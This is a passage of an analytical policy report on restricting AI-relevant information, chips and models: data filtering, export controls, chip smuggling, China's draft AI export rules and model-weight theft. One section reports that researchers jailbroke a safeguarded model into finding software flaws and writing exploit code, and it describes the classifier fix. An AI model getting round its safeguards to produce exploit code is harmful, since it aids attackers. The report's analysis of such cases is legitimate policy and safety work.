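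Filtering didn't help when the prompt contained the missing information, because the models could still understand it. Given the summary of a relevant paper, filtered models answered questions about it well. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the paper could read it without a model. An expert could, but a novice might need the model to explain it. Filtering is therefore most useful when the hazardous documents are hard to find elsewhere.

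This weakness could be useful in a hosted model. A provider could train the model without the hazardous material, keep that material in a separate database, and give the model access to it only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

Developers might also be able to make a model's ignorance last longer. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out medical text and also repeatedly suppressed medical knowledge during training. A model with a billion weights trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. This is promising, but the model was small and the experiment used ordinary medical knowledge as a substitute for dangerous knowledge.

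### Biological models trained without viruses

Some AI models learn from protein or genetic sequences instead of text, and biologists use them to predict what a mutation does or to design new proteins. They are usually small, and developers often publish their weights. Evo 2's training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's excluded many viral proteins. ESM3-open became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but hardly any worse for other proteins.

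Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made a bigger difference to larger models. Without filtering, larger models were much better than smaller ones at predicting viral mutations. With filtering, the improvement from increasing model size was only 36% as large for viral proteins, but 99% as large for non-viral proteins.

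Most of the losses were in retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models predicted best. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation prediction had worsened. Average performance can therefore fall even if the filter has little effect on some viruses. The study also measured prediction rather than harm, and no established test connects the two for such models.

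In models with 650 million weights, leaving out only the proteins of viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the data) had nearly two-thirds of the effect of leaving out all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of the data). Performance also fell mostly on the viral families that the researchers had removed. Regulators could thus restrict a small amount of data with little harm to other research, but they would have to know in advance which viruses matter.

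Maiwald and colleagues estimate that anyone with the removed data could restore the lost performance for less than $100 of computing, so none of these filters is a lasting safeguard on its own. They conclude that governments or developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

### Restricting the data itself

Most existing virus sequences are already public, and nobody can recall all the copies. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, therefore focus on new data, especially measurements of what viruses can do. They base their approach on health research, where scientists already apply for access to sensitive patient records. The five levels in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* would determine how strict the controls are. Jassi Pannu, who worked on both proposals, told Axios that legitimate researchers should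 have the data, but that nobody should post it for anonymous download.

Jaime Yassif of NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also favours tiered access to the large datasets that scientists will produce in the coming years. She considers it an open question whether controls on data about human pathogens would be enough. Maiwald and colleagues' results support narrow controls, since their models didn't readily learn about one viral family from others. But the researchers tested only one type of model, and larger models might generalise better.

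NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a similar system for models, in which developers would sort their tools by risk and check whether users have a legitimate purpose. Data controls and model controls depend on each other. An approved scientist could train a model on restricted data and publish the weights, which would pass on much of what the data contained. Vetting a model's users also achieves little if anyone can train a similar model on public data.

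Delay is the most obvious drawback. The H5N1 dispute showed how hard it is to share details only with people who need them, and in an epidemic thousands of laboratories may need them at once. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this problem for the five-level system. An emergency exemption would help, but officials would have to grant it within days, before anyone knew how dangerous the new virus was. The filtering experiments can't settle this, because they measure how withholding data affects models, not scientists.

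### Whether the results apply to algorithmic know-how

No trial has tested what happens when people or models lack knowledge of how to build AI. The biological results apply only partly to AI, and they may understate or overstate how effective information restrictions would be.

The novices in Hong and colleagues' study failed partly because laboratory work is slow and physical. AI research is more like the computer-based tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study, where models helped a lot. An engineer who tries a new training method can see within hours whether it works and ask an AI model to fix the code. The people a government would want to stop are also skilled engineers, who can judge a model's advice. AI assistance could therefore help outsiders recover secret methods faster than it helps amateurs make viruses.

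Algorithmic know-how would probably be harder to filter too. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Some algorithmic know-how is precise, like a formula for dividing compute between model size and data. Much of the rest overlaps with ordinary programming and mathematics, so a filter broad enough to remove it would make a model worse at the work most customers want. A filtered model could presumably still use a training method if someone pasted the paper into the prompt. Filtering would therefore protect only unpublished methods, which are unlikely to be in the training data anyway.

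Researchers could directly test a restriction on know-how by giving several teams of engineers the same chips and data, letting only some of them use recent methods, and measuring how much computation each team needs to reach a given score. It would be hard to find engineers who don't already know the methods, or AI assistants that weren't trained on published papers describing them. A company with secret methods could avoid both problems by running the trial with newly hired staff before telling them how it trains its models.

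## Observation of chip export controls since 2022

The US government has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. No experiment has measured what happens to AI developers who can't get enough chips, but these controls come close to one. Researchers have estimated how many chips reached Chinese companies anyway and how far Chinese models fell behind.

### How the controls work

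The controls start with a limit on performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security scores a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A company needs a licence to sell a restricted chip to China. Officials review applications either case by case or under a "presumption of denial", which usually means they refuse.

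TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but American export rules also cover many foreign products that depend on American technology. The United States can therefore restrict sales by companies that have never exported anything from the country.

Other controls are meant to stop China from making equivalent chips itself by restricting the machines that print and etch them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended these controls and also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI chip fast enough that the chip doesn't sit idle. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the new rules were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry.

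A Chinese designer might also order chips from a foreign factory under another company's name. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires companies that make and package chips to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless its designer is approved or they can show otherwise.

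### From the A800 to the H200

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded one limit on arithmetic speed and another on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that these chips were about as fast at arithmetic as the restricted A100 and H100, but had slower connections that kept them below the second limit. The US government restricted them in October 2023, after Chinese companies had been buying them for months.

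Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it had fast memory, which matters more for running a model than for training one. The US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, with easier terms for close allies. It also covered model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that companies and allied governments protested, and that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The government formally removed it only in November 2026. Because the rule was never enforced, it provides no evidence about whether worldwide licensing would work.

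In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory. The January 2026 rule put this into effect by moving the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The bureau kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China, perhaps because it wrote the new conditions for shipments from the United States.

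### China turns down most of the H200s

American officials then approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May 11, according to licensing records that a House committee released in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). None of these chips had shipped by May 11. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, still described deliveries as negligible in July.

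By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted companies to depend less on American technology. It approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, and then announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong and several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

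The effect of American controls is harder to measure in late 2026 than in 2023, when China's shortage of Nvidia chips was largely the result of American policy, because the later shortage also resulted partly from a Chinese decision.

### How many chips smugglers brought in

Smuggling seems to have grown after the government closed the H800 loophole. Gregory Allen, an expert on export controls, found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but he wrote in testimony to the House science committee that industry sources had told him of large operations by early 2024. Smugglers became good at hiding these operations. When some learned of a coming inspection, they put the serial numbers of servers already sent to China on other servers.

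The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. One of its sources was a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for restricted chips. The quantities sellers gave implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable.

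Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled over the whole period to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. The low end of the interval is close to the nearly 300,000 suggested by indictments and press investigations, and the rest allows for undetected smuggling.

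On the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. Epoch AI's other figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, so the smuggled share of its computing power could be as low as a fifth or as high as 57%. Smuggling therefore seriously weakened the controls, but it left China far from equal access. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power, even with the smuggled chips.

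Trade statistics support the view that much smuggling goes undetected. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries' trade records often differ for reasons other than smuggling, but rarely by this much.

Prosecutors have caught only part of this trade. According to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*, a case unsealed in December 2025, on the day Trump announced legal H200 sales, concerned $160 million of H100s and H200s. In November 2026 the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and large Nvidia customer, along with six other companies in Southeast Asia. For more than a year, investigators had suspected Megaspeed of smuggling.

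### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. Many of their new data centres sold computing power to China.

Whether these rentals were legal is disputed. The October 2023 rule banned exporting chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not mention renting. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security had also advised that its rules did not cover selling computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The bureau now claims the 2023 rule covered such rentals all along.

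The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, explicitly covers renting out computing power. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. An operator that later begins selling such access also needs a licence, and those already selling it had 90 days to get one. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. It also requires licences for most chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because someone might re-export them.

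Computing power counts as significant if its total TPP exceeds 12 million, at one data centre or across linked ones. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s perform about 10^25 FLOP in a year, so the limit would obstruct a Chinese company that wanted to train a frontier model abroad. It would hardly affect research on algorithms, since about half of the innovations in Barnett's list took less hardware than eight H100s. A company could perhaps also run finished models at several unlinked data centres, each below the limit.

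Congress may tighten these controls. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes three bills. The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling, the AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress more control over chip sales, and the MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach all three to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

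The Chip Security Act would require some form of location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips. The version that a House committee passed in March gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose this (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Reports differ on how long the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues describe a permanent one. The act's provisions on remote access overlap with the November rule. A separate Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the Commerce Department license remote access directly (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

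### Chinese-made chips

China's best-known AI chip is Huawei's Ascend 910C, which analysts generally compare with the H100, a chip from 2022. Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 Ascend 910B and 910C chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. American officials estimated it could make no more than about 200,000. Chinese developers had to share this supply, and frequent defects made the chips harder to use in large training runs.

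The equipment and memory controls probably explain much of this shortfall. Chinese factories can't buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, and at the end of 2025 they were not yet mass-producing high-bandwidth memory. Some Chinese chips also relied on foreign manufacturing that the controls were meant to block. In 2024, analysts who took apart a Huawei processor found that TSMC had made its main component, apparently to fill an order from another Chinese company.

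However, the equipment controls have gaps. ASML expected China to provide about 20% of its 2026 revenue, mostly from older machines that the rules allow. An early version of the MATCH Act would have stopped foreign companies from servicing restricted machines that China already owns, but the version that congressional leaders accepted only requires them to ask for permission.

### The DeepSeek debate

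In January 2025 the success of DeepSeek's R1 convinced many commentators that the controls had failed. DeepSeek had built R1 on its V3 model, and reported that the final training run for V3 took about two months on 2,048 H800s and cost $5.6 million. American companies were spending far more on models of similar ability.

However, the H800 was legal when Nvidia sold it, and it was about as fast as the H100 at arithmetic. DeepSeek's engineers compensated for its slower connections by rewriting the software that moves data between chips. V3 therefore mostly shows that the 2022 rule restricted the wrong property, and it is weak evidence about a rule that covers arithmetic speed. The $5.6 million also excluded earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Some American officials and executives suspected that DeepSeek also had H100s that it should not have been able to get.

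DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. He had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. His remark is compatible with DeepSeek's results, because a company short of chips can still build a strong model with those it has.

### A 25-fold gap in compute and a lag of months

According to outside estimates, the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, while Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26, or 25 times as much. Companies in both countries have released models since then, mostly without publishing how much compute they used, so the current gap could be larger or smaller.

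The gap in ability looks much smaller. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. It estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by about seven months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government, has put DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute also found a lag of months on cyber tasks.

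These evaluators measure different things. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests and calculates how long ago the leading models had the same overall score. Its open-weight category includes American models and leaves out Chinese models whose weights are secret. CAISI runs individual models itself, partly on tests that developers can't see in advance. Hidden tests matter because companies can tune a model to well-known public ones, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. Cyber tasks cover only one skill, and a model may do well at mathematics but lose track during a long attack. The lags, like the copying times for GPT-3 and o1, are counted from a public release.

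A 25-fold gap in compute should produce a lag of roughly this length. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year and algorithms improve by a factor of g each year, the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of 5g a year. A follower with equally good algorithms and a 25th of the leader's compute is therefore log(25)/log(5g) years behind.

Comparing against Grok 4 also makes the gap look unusually large, since GPT-5 matched its performance with about a fifth of the compute. The last column of this table uses the fivefold gap between the largest Chinese training runs and GPT-5.

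| Efficiency gain per year (g) | Expected lag, 25-fold gap | Expected lag, fivefold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 5 months |
| 60 | 7 months | 3 months |

The measured lags of three to seven months are near the bottom of this range for the 25-fold gap and fit the fivefold gap well. Compute could therefore be very important even though the lag is short. The calculation is crude because it assumes that growth is steady and that ability depends only on effective training compute, when data and later training stages also matter.

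By the same formula, if g is 10, tighter controls that halved the follower's compute again would lengthen its lag by only about two months. Keeping new methods from the follower for six months would lengthen the lag by about three and a half months, but publication records give little reason to expect secrets to last that long.

### Why the lag is short

One explanation is that know-how flows freely between the two countries. The table assumes that Chinese developers have algorithms as good as those of American developers, and the evidence supports this reasonably well. DeepSeek took most of its methods from other organisations' papers, and it matched o1 in about four months without seeing OpenAI's method. Chinese developers may also have trained on the outputs of American models, which would give them some of the benefit of American compute. If this explanation is right, the lag should grow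 as American companies publish less and restrict access to their models more tightly. Nobody has yet shown such a change, and it would be hard to distinguish from the effect of scarcer chips.

Supporters of the controls often argue that the effects take years to appear. Chinese companies stockpiled A100s and H800s while they could, and a data centre uses its chips for several years. A fixed stock falls further behind each year as American companies buy newer chips. This argument is plausible for 2023 and 2024, when the leading Chinese developers could still train on legally purchased H800s. It becomes less convincing over time, because a supporter can answer every disappointing result by predicting a later effect. By the end of 2026 the H800s were more than three years old, so any delayed effect should have begun to appear, although smuggling and foreign rentals might have hidden it.

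Benchmarks may also miss part of the controls' effect, because they measure how good a model is and not how many copies a country can run. Training a good model takes a large cluster for a few months, but serving it to hundreds of millions of people takes many chips continuously. If two countries have equally good models but one has ten times as many chips, it can run roughly ten times as many copies. It would gain more economic output and could run more experiments when developing the next model. Epoch AI's figures imply a difference of about this size between China and the rest of the world.

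Chinese companies' behaviour fits this explanation. They sought licences for hundreds of thousands of H200s and rented capacity across Southeast Asia, even though their models were only months behind. The bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expected other buyers to make up the difference, but the forecast suggests that foreign data centres serving China had become a very large business.

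A limit on the number of AI model copies that can be run could hold back a rival's economy or armed forces, but not a terrorist group that needs only one.

Critics argue that the controls push Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently and give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. DeepSeek's work on the H800's slow connections is a good example of the first effect. James reports that by August 2026 domestic chips had taken much of the market Nvidia had lost. But China might have favoured Huawei even without the controls. It had been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022, and in 2026 it turned away American chips it was free to buy. American developers also have strong commercial reasons to use compute efficiently, and Chinese companies can adopt the methods those developers publish. The chip controls have probably sped up Chinese chipmaking somewhat, but the equipment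 controls slow it down, and the available figures don't separate the two effects.

### No comparison without controls

Researchers cannot know what the controls achieved, because they have no similar country with unrestricted access to chips to compare with China. The United States is the only country with a comparable AI industry, and it imposed the controls.

Comparing China before and after October 2022 doesn't isolate the effect of the controls either. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months later, and demand for AI chips rose everywhere. Without the controls, Chinese companies might have bought as many chips per dollar of revenue as American companies did, or they might have invested more slowly because they had less money and their customers paid less. Which of these a researcher assumes largely determines how much of the 25-fold gap they attribute to the controls. Companies also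 changed their behaviour in advance, for example by stockpiling, so the effect has no clear start date.

The 2026 H200 licences could have provided a partial test of the controls. If Chinese companies had received most of the 880,000 approved chips, their computing power would have grown by nearly half from its level at the end of 2025, and researchers could have observed whether the companies' training runs grew and their models caught up. But hundreds of thousands of the chips remained in Hong Kong, and the November rule restricted foreign rentals before anyone could observe the result.

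## Observation of restrictions on models

Governments have much less experience restricting models than chips. Until 2026, AI companies set most of the limits on their own models and could drop them at any time. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off access to two commercial models, and in October China proposed requiring licences to export its most capable models.

### From GPT-2 to the Llama leak

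OpenAI announced GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights, in February 2019. At first it published only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had found no strong evidence of misuse. But two recent graduates of Brown University had already released their own copy in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The staged release therefore kept a model of this size from the public for about six months. It's hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm, since GPT-2 may never have been dangerous.

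OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3. From June 2020 it let approved customers use the model through its API, and it kept a waiting list until November 2021. In 2021 it learned that some players of AI Dungeon, a text game built on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children, and it used its control over access to make the game's developer moderate what players generated.

In February 2023, Meta released the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them, and within weeks programmers were running the smallest version on laptops.

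Vetting works badly for model files because a single careless or dishonest recipient can leak them. If each of 1,000 recipients independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the file, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, whereas Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

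On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded with an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use either model. Anthropic received it at 5:21 pm Eastern time. A log that Willison (2026) published shows that one user, who was sending Fable a test message every minute, lost access at 9:59 pm, less than five hours later.

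Lutnick's second letter, on June 26, exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes some sense, because officials could check a short list of organisations but not Fable's hundreds of millions of users. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

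Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for a set of American organisations that the government had approved, and said it was still coordinating with officials about other partners at home and abroad. In July, National Law Review still described the model as limited to approved American institutions. The formal control had ended by then, but the government apparently still had some influence over who could use the model.

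### A fast order with a poor aim

The restriction took effect quickly because Anthropic could disable both models on its own servers and those of its cloud partners. The procedure was also quick. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told a House committee that is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, don't need formal sign-off from other departments.

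The June order took effect instantly and a customer sued, but the controls ended in less than three weeks, after negotiations and a technical fix. The order fits only the first part of National Law Review's warning that American restrictions on AI take effect instantly and that it takes a lawsuit to undo them.

The order worked quickly but imprecisely. Anthropic shut out everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A company that had verified its customers' identities in advance could have blocked fewer people. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says a full shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic.

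Anthropic's later tests support its claim that the order didn't keep any dangerous ability from anyone. Weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, found the same flaws that Fable did. All the models Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

Kessler, by contrast, said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". He may have been thinking of the capabilities a better jailbreak could unlock, since Mythos 5 shows how capable the underlying model is without Fable's safeguards. But nothing about the order appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules, so outsiders can't compare his evidence with Anthropic's.

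Anthropic eventually settled on a narrow remedy, training a new classifier to screen requests. It reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what users can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. The first criterion measures marginal risk. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on it, a result that would suit Anthropic's interests. But the scale would at least give officials something more specific to act on than the existence of a jailbreak.

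The order may have had a larger effect on other companies. Ten days earlier, President Trump had created a voluntary scheme that let developers give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Mayer Brown reports that on the day of the second letter, another American developer released its newest models to only a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI reportedly agreed to let the government approve certain customers. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route. After the events of June, a developer might reasonably treat the scheme as compulsory.

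### China's three thresholds

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48 on October 16, 2026. It proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence. A large model would need a licence if it meets any one of three thresholds, which ChinaTalk (2026) describes in detail:

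- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least two trillion parameters (weights);
- it has a "global leading" ability, meaning a place in the world's top ten.

ChinaTalk knew of no released Chinese model that had reached 10^26 FLOP of training computation by October, but four had more than two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Models this large can stay below 10^26 FLOP because their mixture-of-experts design uses only some of the parameters for each token. Training computation is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. One of the four, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters but, going by its name, uses only 95 billion for each token. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the figure it gave for the earlier Qwen3, the training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.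 A model that used all 2.4 trillion parameters for every token would have needed about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train on the same tokens.

A parameter threshold therefore suits Chinese models better than a compute threshold, though it is easier to evade. Developers choose how many parameters a model has and could stay just below two trillion. The top-ten test closes this loophole but is vague. The draft does not name a ranking body, and a model could qualify on overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or how often people use it. A cheap, popular model could therefore need a licence even if it is far from the frontier.

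One advantage of the top-ten test over a fixed number is that algorithmic progress doesn't weaken it, because the test moves as models improve. But a moving test suits a government that wants to protect a national lead more than one that fears a particular danger, because a model that can help with cyberattacks remains just as dangerous after ten better ones have appeared.

The draft would require developers to get licences to export weights, key checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, architecture design, and methods for training a model efficiently or running it faster. It would therefore restrict algorithmic know-how as well as models. The American rule of January 2025 controlled only weights, although it claimed authority even over weights that foreigners had trained on American chips.

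China's draft would also ban exports of models trained on "core data", the country's most sensitive data category, and require licences for those trained on "important data", with some exceptions. In the Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a model must meet both the important-data and parameter tests to be controlled. ChinaTalk and the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), treat either test as sufficient, which would cover many more models.

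The draft would also ban exporting some technologies because of what they can do. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists AI systems that write malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and high-performance agents for defence or core government systems. Tools that help find software flaws would need a licence, since defenders use them too. The same announcement would ban exporting some methods for genetically modifying pathogens, according to National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).

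### What the draft leaves open

The controls would not cover anything already made public through open release or published papers. This gives developers a reason to publish before the final rule is issued, and ChinaTalk expects some to bring releases forward.

*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces under the proposed controls. Installing a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export. The American order of June, by contrast, stopped remote access to models whose weights had never left their developer's control. The Chinese approach protects intellectual property better, but the American approach addresses misuse more directly because an attacker can misuse a model through remote access alone.

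The treatment of future open-weight releases is the most puzzling part of the draft. The Ministry of Commerce says it will provide simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for these releases and for companies that run models on their own servers abroad. If officials approve every open release, they will learn what developers publish but won't keep many weights in China. If they attach conditions, such as removing offensive cyber abilities, those conditions could affect open models everywhere. The ministry hasn't settled these details, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to treat the planned exceptions as if they already applied.

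The registration requirement in Announcement 48 took effect on the day the announcement appeared. Companies must register with the ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies, even if they had begun the export earlier. The requirement applies when a company sells a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases. On its form, the ministry also asks about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk suspects may refer to open releases. Akin considers the scope of the requirement unsettled.

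Registration is not a licence, and its main purpose for now seems to be showing officials what companies export. The proposed bans and licences were still a draft when the consultation closed on November 15, and no final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December. Two law firm notes posted on December 1 and 3, Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), still describe a proposal. This is weak evidence, because law firms often post notes weeks after writing them.

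### How Chinese developers responded

Some companies changed their releases before any ban took effect. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that by mid-November Alibaba had launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights. Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

These changes fit the draft closely, but it may not have caused them. Under the draft, a company that keeps its weights and sells only remote access wouldn't need a licence, and one that removes offensive cyber abilities is less likely to fall under the ban on attack tools. Alibaba also had a commercial reason, because it can charge more for a model that nobody else can host. Developers had safety reasons too, since researchers at the security company CrowdStrike had just reported that hackers used a DeepSeek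 model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Z.AI had already reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights in August, two months before the draft.

It is also unclear how long reductions in cyber abilities will last. Attacking software draws on ordinary programming skill, which is probably harder to filter out than precise facts about viruses, and users can retrain an open-weight model on whatever its developer removed. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, called removing such material from training data a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but "not perfect".

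### Theft of weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards or anyone watching. In a 2024 report on securing weights, RAND listed 38 ways to steal them, from bribing employees to exploiting hardware flaws. RAND thought that protecting weights against the most capable states would take years of further investment and probably government help.

Models from smaller companies have leaked. In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared online, and the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it. No comparable theft of an American frontier model seems to have been publicly reported, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, because a state that stole one would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

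Developers can slow the theft of model weights by limiting how fast data leaves their servers. A terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours to copy at a gigabit per second but about three months at a megabit per second. Anthropic introduced such limits in 2025. The limits don't stop an employee who can carry out a storage drive, and they don't help if a developer installs the weights in many data centres and one has poor security.

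Chip controls raise the value of stolen weights, because a thief needs far fewer chips to run a model than to train one. The US government's January 2026 rule on H200 exports requires cloud companies that receive the chips to promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on them, according to National Law Review.

### Distillation through ordinary access

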